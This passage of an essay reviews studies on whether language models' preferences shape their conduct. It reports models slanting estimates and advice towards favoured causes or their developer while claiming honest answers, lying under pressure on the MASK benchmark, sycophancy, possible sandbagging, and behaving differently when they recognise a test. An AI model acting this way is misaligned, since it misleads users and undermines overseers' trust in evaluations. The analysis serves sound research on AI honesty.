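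The researchers considered some simpler explanations. A wider gap in utility did not lead to better work, and the models wrote no better to save 1,000 human lives than when nothing was at stake, which counts against the idea that they didn't prefer the better outcomes strongly enough. Nor were they already doing their best, since they wrote much better than the baseline when given a plea for effort, but not when a preferred outcome was at stake. Letting the models reason before writing their essays didn't help either.

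A reader of the forum post objected that the models could probably tell the scenario was fake. The reply was that the models wrote worse when the same kind of prompt included harmful outcomes, such as research into biological weapons that target ethnic groups. The models' written reasoning also showed belief in the scenario much more often than suspicion.

This reply shows that the models noticed the outcomes, but it doesn't quite show that they believed the outcomes were real. Developers train models not to help with weapons research, and that training could affect what a model writes even when it thinks the scenario is fictional. The models' written reasoning is more direct evidence, but the post's main results come from models with reasoning switched off.

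Another possibility is that the models cared about the pandas but treated the work as a professional would. A good translator works equally hard whichever charity benefits, and the study did not test whether people would write better essays about cycle lanes to save pandas. But a professional who always does her best can't do better when asked to try harder, whereas the models could, and the prospect of saving 1,000 people didn't lead them to do so.

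The effect of harmful outcomes is harder to reconcile with the claim that models' preferences don't motivate them. A model that writes worse when its success would fund a biological weapon is acting as if it disliked biological weapons. The researchers treat this effect separately because they chose the harmful outcomes themselves, not from each model's ranking, and chose ones that developers had probably trained models to avoid. But an aversion that comes from training can still affect conduct. The post also reports a significant effect at the widest gaps in utility, which seems to come from models writing worse for policies they ranked low. Models may therefore put less effort into outcomes they dislike without putting more into outcomes they like.

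### When preferences affect advice

The models in this experiment ranked people from sub-Saharan Africa well above people from Western Europe, and atheists and Muslims well above Christians. *Do LLMs Have Desires?* suggests that preferences like these are "likely not a safety concern", since they don't motivate the models. But such preferences could do harm without making a model work harder, just as a biased judge can do a lot of damage without working any harder than a fair one.

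*When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, found that models' advice about donations and their refusals of requests followed their preferences, while the effects on task performance were mixed or absent. This agrees with the writing experiment's finding on effort, but it also suggests that a preference with no effect on an essay could affect a recommendation.

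*Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) does find that models were more likely to choose a task when they said it motivated them more than another, and that reported motivation correlated strongly with effort and performance. Another reader raised this finding as an objection to *Do LLMs Have Desires?* The reply was that a model that says it likes a task may be predicting how well it will do. A child who says she likes arithmetic is often good at it, but that doesn't show that liking it makes her good. The writing experiment avoids this problem by keeping the task the same and changing only what success would bring about.

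However, it also requires a general preference to predict behaviour on a specific, unrelated task. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* points out that earlier studies of the gap between what models report about themselves and what they do relied on broad personality traits, which predict particular acts only weakly even in people. People's stated intentions to do a specific thing predict their behaviour substantially better. A general fondness for pandas may likewise be a poor predictor of how a person or a model will write about cycle lanes.

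Games allow a closer comparison between a model's preferences and its actions. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated how much weight models gave to a partner's payoff, to the environment and to inequality. It made one set of estimates from the one-off decisions that economists and psychologists use to measure people's preferences, and another from the models' choices in strategic games. Every model gave a lot of weight to the environment in the one-off decisions and substantially less in the games. Models also gave less weight to their partners' payoffs in the games, and they gave little weight to inequality in either setting.

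One explanation is that a model can give the generous answer to a question about generosity without acting generously in a game, much as models' stated values poorly predicted their choices in everyday dilemmas. But a game can also give a considerate player reasons to be less generous. Someone who would happily share with a stranger may hold back from a partner she expects to exploit her.

### Estimates that land on the good side

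Language models often answer questions whose answers the user can't easily check, which gives their preferences another way to affect what they do. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) tested whether models slant such answers towards outcomes they favour. In one test, the user asks for the most accurate possible estimate of an obscure quantity, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes, and mentions a bet with a friend. If the estimate is above a certain threshold, they will donate to a good cause, and otherwise they will donate to a bad one. A second version of the prompt swaps the causes.

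The researchers set the threshold at the median of the model's own estimates without a bet. A model that ignored the bet should therefore land on the good side about half the time. If p is the proportion of estimates on the good side, averaged over the two versions, then

bias = 2(p − 0.5)

An unbiased model scores 0, and one whose estimates always favour the good cause scores 1. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all scored about 0.8, which means roughly 90% of their estimates favoured the good cause. GPT-5.6 scored lowest of the frontier models, at 0.16, or 58% of estimates.

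In one example, an estimate under 40 million would send the money to the good cause. A summary of Claude Opus 4.6's reasoning shows it starting at 54 million, then lowering its estimate to 52.6, 48, 41 and finally 36 million by assuming fewer spots on each giraffe. It also stated that it was giving its honest best estimate regardless of the bet. A Qwen model in the same situation wrote in its reasoning that it should aim for the side of the threshold that helped the good cause. Both models were biased, but only the Qwen model acknowledged this in its reasoning.

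It isn't clear which value causes this. The bias was at or near its highest when the estimate decided only whether the user and her friend had to run 200 metres naked. Claude models showed a smaller bias, in the user's favour, when the estimate decided whether she or her friend would pick the charity. So the models may partly be trying to please her. In this test, Betley and colleagues also infer the models' moral values from the same estimates those values are supposed to explain. The results show that an answer's consequences can influence it, but not that a preference measured elsewhere would predict that influence.

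Another of their tests does measure preferences separately. The researchers had models rate how much they liked 100 leisure activities, from hiking to hunting. In new conversations, a group of friends in Los Angeles asked the model to choose completely at random between two of these activities. GPT-5.5's ratings correlated at 0.82 with how often it picked each activity.

People are bad at choosing randomly too, so the researchers gave the models tools. One tool returned the current time to a millionth of a second. A model could use this as a coin by deciding beforehand that an even last digit meant the first option. GPT-5.5 used the tool every time, but the correlation fell only to 0.53, because the model often decided what the number meant after seeing it. With a tool that flipped a coin, it fell to 0.14. When Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 reasoned for as long as their settings allowed, they showed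 no bias, even without tools.

GPT-5.5 might have been choosing what it thought would be best for the friends. To check, the researchers asked it to rate how good each activity would be for the user. Its choices still correlated with its own liking at 0.49 after controlling for these ratings, and with the ratings at 0.40 after controlling for its liking. Since the two sets of ratings were very similar, it is hard to say how much each contributed.

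Some of the biases could affect more important decisions than a weekend outing. In one test, a user with an interesting job asks for research on whether to leave it for a duller but better-paid one. A well-known paper on how employees can make a dull job meaningful tends to support taking the duller job. Claude Fable 5 cited it in 50% of answers when the duller job was at Anthropic, Claude's developer, but in only 15% when the user already worked there. Claude models also gave a lower probability that the AI boom would collapse when the user was thinking of investing in Anthropic. GPT models showed no such bias toward OpenAI on either question, and Gemini leaned slightly against Google. These biases were mostly small, and the researchers developed most of the tests on Claude models, so the results are not a fair way to rank companies.

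### Different jobs, different preferences

A model might also express different preferences in different kinds of work. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O’Flynn and colleagues (2026) took 50 outcomes like those in *Utility Engineering* and had five models choose between them in five settings. In one setting, the model just answered the question. In the others, it had to choose as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. It could reason for a few hundred words before choosing. Together with a similar experiment about countries, this produced more than 1.2 million decisions.

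The broad order of the outcomes hardly changed, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between any two settings for the same model. The correlation is high partly because some comparisons are easy, such as saving a life against owing money. Within a single category of outcome, the order was often less stable, particularly for human lives and animals. Overall, 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two settings. In the school-essay setting, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing a death in six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions in the video-blog setting and for none in the other three settings.

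These changes are larger than rewording alone would produce. The experiment about countries used questions such as which of two countries has "better vibes" or a higher life expectancy. Changing the setting significantly changed Llama 3.3 70B's choices in 37% of comparisons, compared with 10% for rephrasing the question and 5% for changing the randomness of the model's answers.

The study's figures for exchange rates are less persuasive. For each pair of outcomes, the researchers divided one utility by the other in each setting and compared the largest ratio with the smallest. For the median pair, the largest was 2.47 times the smallest. But the largest of five estimates will exceed the smallest even if they differ only by chance, and dividing by a utility close to zero magnifies small errors. The researchers also say that the monetary equivalent of a life can nearly double between settings,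 because the ratio of a life's utility to that of a large sum of money changes by a factor of 1.89. This would follow only if utility were proportional to the amount of money, which is unlikely for models whose utilities rise with the logarithm of the amount.

Trhlik and colleagues suggest that more capable models are more sensitive to the setting. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed significant changes in rank in 33% of comparisons, against 12% for Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model. But Claude's preferences didn't move further, with an average change of 2.6 places against 2.7 for Llama. Claude's answers may be less noisy, which would make changes of the same size easier to detect. Five models are also too few to establish a trend.

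A change of setting may also affect what a model infers it should write without affecting its preferences. A speechwriter who argues for low taxes on Monday and high taxes on Tuesday may be writing for a different client, with no change in her own views. The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate a change in a model's preferences from a change in its estimate of what the user expects. The difference matters to anyone who wants to know whether the model has values of its own. For many other purposes it doesn't, because a slanted judgement in a news article will have the same effect on readers either way.

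### Do these findings conflict?

Most of the results in *Value Leakage* and *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* are compatible, although the papers seem to reach opposite conclusions. The writing experiment measured whether a preferred outcome makes a model do better work, while most of the tests in *Value Leakage* measured whether it changes which number, paper or activity a model gives. A model could show the second effect without the first, just as an accountant might round figures in a favourite client's favour without ever working late for that client.

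An exploratory experiment in the appendix of *Value Leakage* did measure effort, and its result is the one point of tension. Betley and colleagues asked three models to send a small amount of bitcoin to various recipients, using a payment tool that always returned an error, and counted how many times each model tried before giving up. The more a model said it would like a donation to a recipient, the more times it tended to try, with correlations of 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

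With fewer than 20 recipients, the two lower correlations could easily be due to chance. The highest is less likely to be, but it may not show that liking a recipient makes a model try harder. GPT-5.5 usually refused to send money to American political parties, and all three models refused to send any to a charity linked to Hamas. The researchers excluded refusals from the count, but a model that is reluctant to make a payment and doesn't refuse may readily give up after an error message. Models in the writing experiment also did worse work for outcomes they had reason to avoid, so the two findings may reflect the same effect.

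The recipient was also part of the task in the bitcoin experiment, while the panda project was unrelated to the essay. The two studies used different models, too. The writing experiment left out the latest frontier models because of their cost, so it can't rule out that preferences influence effort more in the most capable systems. Giving the same models both tasks, with the same outcomes at stake, would help settle this.

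The study of settings offers another possible explanation for the null result in the writing experiment. The experimenters ranked outcomes by asking bare questions, then used the ranking to predict behaviour in a competition. They also compared outcomes within a single category, such as different nationalities, where Trhlik and colleagues found less stable rankings. An outcome that a model ranked high might have mattered less to it while it was writing an essay. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the rank correlation between settings still averaged 0.88 for outcomes about human lives. Most outcomes from the top third should therefore have stayed well above those from the bottom third.

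### Knowing the truth and telling it

If preferences affect some kinds of conduct, does conduct improve as models become more capable? The correlations in *Safetywashing* were discouraging, since more capable models were more sycophantic and did more harm in text adventure games. Richard Ren, who led that study, later led *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), a larger test of honesty designed to separate it from accuracy, which tests such as TruthfulQA tend to mix with it. A model is accurate if what it believes is true, and honest if it doesn't state what it believes to be false.

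To find out what a model believes, the researchers ask it a factual question several times in neutral terms. For example, they might ask whether the poverty rate in the United States was above 5% in 2020. They then put the model in a situation that gives it a reason to say something false, such as drafting a press statement. If B is the model's belief, S its statement under pressure and T the truth, then the model is accurate when B = T and lies when S ≠ B. The honesty score is the proportion of cases in which it doesn't lie:

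honesty = 1 − P(lie)

If the poverty rate was 11.4%, a model that believes it was 9% and says so under pressure is inaccurate but honest, while a model that knows the right figure and puts 4% in a press statement is lying. A test that compared only the statement with the truth would count both as the same kind of failure.

The benchmark has 1,500 such cases, written by people. Across 27 models from five families, those trained with more computing power tended to know more but lie more often. Training compute had a rank correlation of 87.3% with accuracy and −59.9% with honesty. No leading model was openly honest in more than 46% of cases, because models that didn't lie often avoided giving a clear answer. Grok 2 lied in 63% of cases, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%.

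The negative correlation doesn't necessarily mean that larger models are more inclined to lie. When a model's neutral answers are inconsistent, the researchers record that it has no belief, so the case can't count as a lie. Suppose a small model has a belief in 50% of cases and lies in 60% of those. It lies in 30% of all cases, so its honesty score is 70%. A larger model has a belief in 90% of cases and lies in 40% of those. It lies in 36% of all cases, so its score is only 64%, even though it is less likely to lie when it has a belief.

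Obedience could have a similar effect. In some of the cases, the model lies to the user, but in others it produces material the user could use to deceive someone else. A more capable model may be better at working out what the user wants and providing it. Writing a false press statement because a client wants one is still dishonest, but it may be a different fault from being willing to deceive the client.

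Even after allowing for both points, the results give no evidence that knowing more makes a model more honest. If it did, we would expect honesty to correlate positively with capability despite these effects, but the correlation is clearly negative. Ren and colleagues conclude that differences in honesty probably come from developers' design decisions and later training, not from capability alone. Consistent with this, DeepSeek-R1 lied less than DeepSeek-V3 (42.9% against 53.5%), and Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied less than Claude 3.5 Sonnet (26.6% against 33.4%). A company can therefore make its newer models more honest even while honesty falls with size across the industry.

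### Successive models

The models in *The MASK Benchmark* are now old. Betley and colleagues tested more recent ones in *Value Leakage* and found that newer models were generally less biased than older ones. In the test with the bet, Qwen3.6 was much less biased than Qwen3.5, and Kimi K2.6 less than Kimi K2.5. But Claude Opus 4.8 was about as biased as Opus 4.6 on the bet, and neither was consistently better or worse than Opus 4.7 across the tests of bets and company loyalty. Betley and colleagues also tried to reproduce an older finding that models deliberately underperform in tests of dangerous capabilities, and couldn't find the effect in current models.

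Developers' own audits also show improvement on some tests. In a common test of whether a model's reasoning is honest, researchers hide a clue to the answer in the prompt and check whether the model admits to using it. According to Betley and colleagues, Anthropic reported that Claude 4 used such clues substantially less often than before. In later reports, the company replaced this test with broader audits of behaviour, and in recent ones it describes Claude models as honest overall, with some exceptions.

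Yet on most of their new tests, Betley and colleagues found the same models giving biased answers without mentioning the bias. The audits may still have been right about what they measured. A model that has stopped using planted clues has improved in that respect, but it may have learned only to ignore planted clues, or to recognise when someone is testing it. An improvement on a familiar test is stronger evidence of better values if it also appears on tests the developer didn't know about.

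The opposite mistake is to treat every rise in harmful behaviour as a change in values. For a model to do harm on purpose, it has to try and it has to succeed:

P(harm) = P(attempt) × P(success, given an attempt)

If a model attempts something harmful in 20% of cases and succeeds in 30% of its attempts, it does harm in 6% of all cases. A more capable successor that makes just as many attempts but succeeds in 90% of them does harm in 18%. That threefold increase matters when deciding whether to release the successor, even though it is no more inclined to do harm than the old model. If the successor made attempts in only 10% of cases, it would be less inclined to do harm than the old model but would still do harm more often, in 9% of cases.

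Conduct also depends on opportunity. GPT-5.5 presumably liked the same leisure activities whether it had a clock or a coin, but the coin gave it much less room to act on its preferences. A comparison within one model, like this one or the one between recipients of bitcoin, keeps abilities the same, but abilities differ between models. Gemini 3.1 Pro made far more attempts to send bitcoin than the other two models. When it could choose the recipient, it was still trying in 68% of cases when the researchers stopped it after 300 turns. That could reflect a strong preference for making the donation, but it could equally reflect a general habit of persisting, whether the cause is good or bad.

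## Shared training data and other explanations of the correlations

Several processes could make ethics scores rise with capability and stated preferences converge without any insight into what is worth wanting. Each leads us to expect something the unity thesis does not, so we can look for evidence that distinguishes it from that thesis.

### The same text

*Utility Engineering* favours an explanation based on pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers train their models on many of the same books and websites, which reflect their writers' values. To predict how a news story about falling poverty continues, a model has to learn that people usually welcome a fall in poverty. If the model later draws on such patterns when it chooses between outcomes, it will express the writers' values, and so will other models that learned from the same text.

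The researchers hypothesize that shared training data explains the correlations, but they did not test this by training models on different text. They argue by analogy that large models may come to represent values in similar ways, as they do with facts.

If models' values come from the text they learn to predict, two equally capable models trained on very different text should have different values. A model that predicts better should also reproduce the writers' prejudices as faithfully as their wisdom. The unity thesis suggests instead that better reasoners would reject at least some of those prejudices and reach similar conclusions from different starting points.

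The analogy relies on research into representations, the lists of numbers that a neural network computes for each input. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that networks are coming to represent the world in the same way, even when they learn from different kinds of data. One proposed reason is that few representations work well for many tasks at once, so training on more tasks leaves fewer options. The paper also suggests that larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, and that networks tend towards simple solutions. Among 78 vision models, those that performed well on a wide range of tasks had the most similar representations, while those of weaker models varied more.

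Huh and colleagues then compared language models with vision models, using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each picture, they found the ten other pictures that the vision model represented most similarly. They did the same for its caption with the language model, and counted how many of the ten neighbours matched. Better language models agreed more with vision models, but the highest score was only 0.16, meaning that fewer than two of the ten neighbours matched on average. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this is strong agreement obscured by noise or just weak agreement.

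Later tests suggest that the agreement between vision and language models is fairly weak. The original test used only 1,024 pictures, as Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) note in *Back into Plato's Cave*. If a collection contains only a few cars, both models will treat them as neighbours because nothing else is closer. In a collection of millions, the vision model can find cars in the same pose, while the language model finds captions that mention the same make. When the researchers searched among 15 million pictures, agreement between one vision model and one language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. They also found that agreement improves with better language models but levels off among recent ones. They conclude that the two kinds of model share broad categories, such as cars, but not a detailed picture of the world.

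Size can also make networks look more alike than they are. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that some similarity measures give a positive score even to unrelated networks. If a network describes each of n inputs with d numbers, this spurious score grows roughly in proportion to d/n. More layers have a similar effect, because researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks give 144 comparisons and two 48-layer networks give 2,304, so the larger pair has more chances of a high score.

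Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by shuffling the data so that pictures no longer matched their captions, and counting only similarity above what the shuffled data produced. Most of the convergence then disappeared from measures that compare whole representations. Networks still placed the same items close together more often than chance would predict, but the distances between those items matched no better than chance.

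Researchers still disagree about how to interpret this. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) objects that such comparisons change two things at once: whether a measure covers near neighbours or the whole collection, and whether it records which items are related or how far apart they are. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) also attributes the conflicting results to different criteria for similarity. It finds that the training procedure and objective determine which criteria separately trained models reliably meet.

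The convergence on facts is therefore more limited than *Utility Engineering*'s analogy suggests. Even complete convergence wouldn't give models the same preferences. A model that ranked an asteroid strike as highly desirable and one that ranked it as highly undesirable could both represent it as similar to an earthquake. To arrive at the same preferences, models would have to learn from the shared text which outcomes to favour, as well as how outcomes are related.

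### Learning people's mistakes

If capable models simply recover what is in their training text, they should recover its faults too. Huh and colleagues expect larger models' biases to "more accurately reflect the data's biases", where smaller models might exaggerate them. They infer this from their hypothesis and did not measure it, but some findings about preferences fit it. Larger models discount the future more hyperbolically, as people often do, and the average values of ten leading models in everyday dilemmas closely matched those of a group of people.

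Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, tested copying more directly with GPT-4o and a Qwen model. They told the models that two currencies, Tenits and Tanas, were worth exactly the same, but that people preferred 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas. The models then chose between a fixed sum in one currency and a lottery that paid 10 units of one or the other. They strongly favoured the fixed sum when it was in the currency people preferred, though less so when that meant accepting a smaller amount.

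This might be reasonable, since people could have had a good reason to prefer Tenits. So the researchers changed the report to say that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas. Anyone who valued the currencies equally would make that choice, so it isn't evidence that people prefer Tenits. The models still favoured Tenits. In another experiment, the models read scientific papers that described loss aversion (giving losses more weight than equal gains) as a bias. The more loss aversion a paper reported, the more the models showed in their own choices.

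These results suggest that models can copy a preference without understanding whether there is a reason for it. But the prompt about currencies also said that people "tend to treat them differently", so a human reader might also have guessed that Tenits were the favourite. In the experiment with scientific papers, the researchers told the models to use only the information provided, so the models may just have been following instructions. In every case the models read about people's behaviour in the prompt, so the experiments don't show how the same information would affect a model if it appeared in the training data.

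Zhang and colleagues compared 106 models with people in the World Values Survey and found that most models differed from even the most similar country by more than the two most dissimilar countries differed from each other. This counts against the simplest version of the training-data explanation, that models reproduce the average values of humanity, because their answers should then resemble those of some human population. The models' values could still come from text, since people who publish a lot are not a fair sample of humanity, and people may write about nobler values than they report in a survey. But the finding suggests that something besides average human opinion determines which values models end up with.

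### The same teachers

Zhang and colleagues think that this other influence is post-training. Many companies want an assistant that is helpful, polite and harmless, and give their raters similar instructions. These companies also train their models on synthetic data, which is text written by other models. A company may do this deliberately, to teach a new model cheaply, or by accident, because so much text online now comes from chatbots. A model trained on another model's answers can acquire its preferences as well as its skills.

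If post-training explains the correlations, chat models should be more alike than the base models they came from, and models should most resemble the ones whose output they were trained on. Companies with different rules should also produce models with different values. If the unity thesis is right, a company's rules should matter less as its models get better at reasoning.

In the survey by Zhang and colleagues, proprietary models clustered more tightly than open ones. The researchers attribute this to alignment practices, but proprietary models also tend to be more capable, and several in the study came from the same company. The clusters appear on a two-dimensional map of ten-dimensional data, which can distort distances. Post-training also can't be the whole explanation, because it moved early Llama models and Qwen models in different directions, and suitable prompts can bring out similar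 answers even in base models.

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests from real users, collected 50 answers to each request from every model, and measured how similar the answers were in meaning. Answers from different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair of models, whereas answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. When asked to describe a range of phone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our". The researchers mention shared data and synthetic data as possible causes, but say the exact causes remain unclear.

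*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that this comparison makes models look too similar, because two descriptions of phone cases are bound to be more alike than a description of phone cases and a recipe. Among pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, 20% to 32% still had a similarity above 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so this effect doesn't explain all of the similarity. Neither study compared the models with people answering the same requests.

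Models may give the same answer simply because it is a common one. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the answers compared it to a river. People have made that comparison for centuries, so a model could have learned it from human writing, from another model or from raters who liked it. The same problem arises with values. If two assistants both recommend an honest conversation with a difficult colleague, we can't tell from their agreement where they learned to recommend it.

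### Agreeing on the wrong answer

Shared wrong answers are better evidence of a connection between two models than shared right answers. Two students who both write that Canberra is the capital of Australia may have learned it separately, but if they both write Wagga Wagga, they probably had the same teacher or copied from each other. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, therefore looked at multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong and counted how often they chose the same wrong answer.

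The HELM leaderboard had results for 71 models on 14,042 questions. When two of these models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, which had 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random picks.

Models from the same company agreed more on wrong answers, by 6.6 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2.2 on HELM. More accurate models also agreed more on wrong answers, even after the researchers controlled for company and, on Hugging Face, for architecture and size. The estimated increase for two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average is about 5 points on Hugging Face and 13.5 on HELM.

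Agreement on wrong answers is a problem for the view that models increasingly agree because they see what is right, since they can't see that a wrong answer is right. It is evidence of some common influence, whether from pre-training or post-training.

However, accurate models might make the same mistakes for less interesting reasons. An accurate model gets only the hardest questions wrong, and these may have one especially tempting wrong answer. The official answers may also contain mistakes, in which case better models would agree on some "wrong" answers because they are right. Weak models often guess, so their wrong answers vary more. This guessing is a form of noise, which could affect every comparison between weak and strong models.

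### Noise in small models

Random errors in small models' answers make their preferences look less similar than they are. Statisticians call this attenuation, and it follows a simple formula, provided that the errors in the two sets of measurements are unrelated:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability₁ × reliability₂)

The reliability of a measurement is the proportion of its variation that reflects real differences rather than error. If the true correlation between two models' preferences is 0.9 and both sets of measurements have a reliability of 0.3, the observed correlation is 0.9 × 0.3, or 0.27. If the reliability is 0.95, it is about 0.86. A researcher could therefore find a correlation of 0.27 between two weak models and 0.86 between two strong ones, even though the true correlation is the same for both pairs. *Utility Engineering* uses cosine similarity instead of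 correlation, but the two are equal when both lists of utilities average zero.

If noise explains convergence, a small model's answers should vary between repeated tests about as much as they differ from other small models' answers, and the trend should disappear after correction for reliability. If small models really have different values, each model's answers should stay much the same across tests but differ from those of other models.

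The researchers behind *Utility Engineering* used a setting that allows the answers to vary, so asking each question ten times should help a lot with random errors. If one answer has a reliability of r, the average of k answers has a reliability of

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

as long as the errors are independent. With r = 0.3 and k = 10, the reliability rises to 0.81, and the observed correlation in the example rises from 0.27 to 0.73. Comparing each outcome with many others reduces random error further. Simple randomness is therefore unlikely to account for a very large difference in similarity between small and large models.

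Swapping the order of the options also cancels a constant bias towards "A" or "B". But repetition doesn't correct errors that recur. If a small model misunderstands what a national carbon tax is, it will do so every time, whichever option comes first. To detect such errors, researchers need to change the wording and see whether the preferences stay the same. *Utility Engineering* does this in its robustness checks, but only for two capable models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. The same checks on the smallest models would make it much clearer how far their disagreement comes from misunderstanding.

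Even then, misunderstanding may be hard to separate from a difference in values. A model that doesn't know what a carbon tax does can't have considered and rejected the idea. If learning what the tax does brings its preference closer to those of larger models, it has gained factual knowledge rather than better judgement about which goals to pursue.

### Counting relatives as separate cases

How much we can learn from any correlation across models also depends on how many independent cases there are. A drug trial of 26 patients from three families would tell us less than a trial of 26 unrelated patients. Language models are often closely related too, because they are different sizes of the same model or share training data, architecture or an ancestor.

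Two models may be related without any obvious sign of it. On HELM, Kim and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, a model from the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers know of no publicly stated connection between the two. Treating them as separate cases would mean counting almost the same set of mistakes twice.

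Models from the largest companies can also behave like near-copies of each other. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. The usual range for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. When n forecasters' errors have an average correlation of ρ, averaging their forecasts is about as useful as averaging the forecasts of this many independent ones:

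n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For the three models, the result is about 1.2, compared with about 2.1 for three people with a correlation of 0.2. The comparison is rough because the human figures come from earlier research and part of the correlation arises when a surprising event makes everyone wrong.

Non-independence affects the uncertainty of a correlation as well. To find an approximate 95% interval for a correlation r across n cases, we convert r to

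z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

then add and subtract 1.96 / √(n − 3), and convert the two results back. The table applies this to three correlations from *Safetywashing*, first as if its 26 chat models were independent and then as if they amounted to ten independent cases. Ten is only an illustration, though eight of the 26 belong to one family. The intervals are also slightly too narrow, because the study used rank correlations.

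| Test | Correlation with capability | Interval for 26 cases | Interval for ten cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | 0.82 | 0.64 to 0.92 | 0.40 to 0.96 |
| Sycophancy | −0.67 | −0.84 to −0.38 | −0.91 to −0.07 |
| MACHIAVELLI | −0.50 | −0.74 to −0.14 | −0.86 to 0.19 |

The correlation between capability and moral knowledge is clearly positive either way. But if there are only ten independent cases, the data on harm in text adventure games are compatible with more capable models behaving much worse, the same or slightly better. Conclusions about conduct are therefore less secure than conclusions about knowledge.

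Adding more models to a study won't necessarily help, because ten variants of Llama mostly add information about Llama. Researchers can do better by comparing models within each family and then checking whether different families show the same trend.

### Companies that can afford everything

The companies that can afford the largest training runs can also afford the most careful post-training. Their models may therefore be both more capable and better behaved because the companies have more money to spend on each.

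If this explanation is right, the correlation between capability and safety should be much weaker among base models, which have had no post-training, and weaker among models that have had similar amounts of post-training.

The evidence is mostly against the idea that extra effort in post-training explains why more capable models score higher on tests of moral knowledge. In *Safetywashing*, ETHICS scores correlated with capability only somewhat less strongly among base models, which have had no post-training, than among chat models. The same was true of MT-Bench, on which some of the best base models outscored many chat models. Extra effort in post-training may strengthen these correlations, but most of each correlation is already present in base models.

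Sycophancy is a problem for this explanation too. More capable models are more sycophantic, and the correlation is almost the same in base models as in chat models. Post-training therefore doesn't seem to be the main cause, at least among the older models in that study. One possible cause is that people in written conversations often go along with what has just been said, and more capable models are better at continuing that pattern.

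The effort companies put into safety is a more plausible explanation for differences in newer models' conduct. In the comparisons by Wang, Han and colleagues, safety varied a lot between companies, but within a company, more capable models were not consistently safer or less safe. This is roughly what we would expect if safe conduct depends on what a company chooses to work on.

Researchers can't easily control for post-training effort, because companies rarely publish how much they spend on it. Training compute can't be used in its place because it is too closely correlated with capability. Among chat models, MT-Bench scores have a 79.8% correlation with compute, almost the same as their correlation with capability. To separate the effects of effort and capability, a study would need models that differ in capability but have had the same post-training, or copies of one base model that have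 had different amounts of it.

### Models that recognise a test

More capable models may also be better at detecting tests. Test questions often have a recognisable style, and some famous tests appear in the models' training data. A model that recognises a test can give the answer the testers seem to want, even if it would act differently outside the test.

Suppose two models both behave safely 95% of the time when they recognise a test and 70% of the time otherwise. The weaker model recognises 10% of tests and the stronger one 60%. The weaker model will score 72.5% and the stronger one 85%, even though customers would find them equally safe.

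If this is what happens, the gap between how models behave in tests and how they behave in ordinary use should widen as they become more capable. The unity thesis gives no reason to expect such a gap, since an agent with good ends would behave well whether or not it thought anyone was watching.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues have shown that safety scores can rise sharply when researchers tell the models that they are being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. This means that models can behave more cautiously than they usually do, and that a test could prompt them to do so. It doesn't show how often models recognise tests without being told, or whether recognition alone would have the same effect.

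More capable models might recognise tests and behave better during them. This could inflate a positive correlation between capability and safety, but it is a poor explanation for the negative correlations found in tests of sycophancy and harmful conduct. If more capable models were behaving better during those tests, their ordinary conduct would be even worse than their scores suggest.

Recognizing a test could also affect stated preferences. *Utility Engineering* placed some of its questions after long records of software repairs, and the preferences of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini hardly changed. But the questions still looked like test questions. Recognition probably matters little for a choice between a kayak and a horse, which has no obvious right answer. It may matter more for a question about whether an AI should seize power by force, because a capable model will be able to predict which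 answer its developers want. This could explain some of the growing aversion to coercive power.

### Could copying be a way of understanding?

A defender of the unity thesis can accept that models get their values from human text but deny that this is a rival explanation. People learn most of their values from others too. A child may first learn from her parents and stories that cruelty is wrong, and later understand why. Chemistry students around the world agree about the structure of water because they read similar textbooks, but this doesn't mean they fail to understand chemistry.

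The defender can add that human writing contains arguments about morality as well as moral opinions, so a model has to predict how people defend their views, which objections they find troubling and when they change their minds. Memorising every opinion separately would be inefficient. If Huh and colleagues are right that large networks tend towards simple solutions that work for many tasks, a capable model might learn the reasons that connect those opinions, and so understand the values it learned from text.

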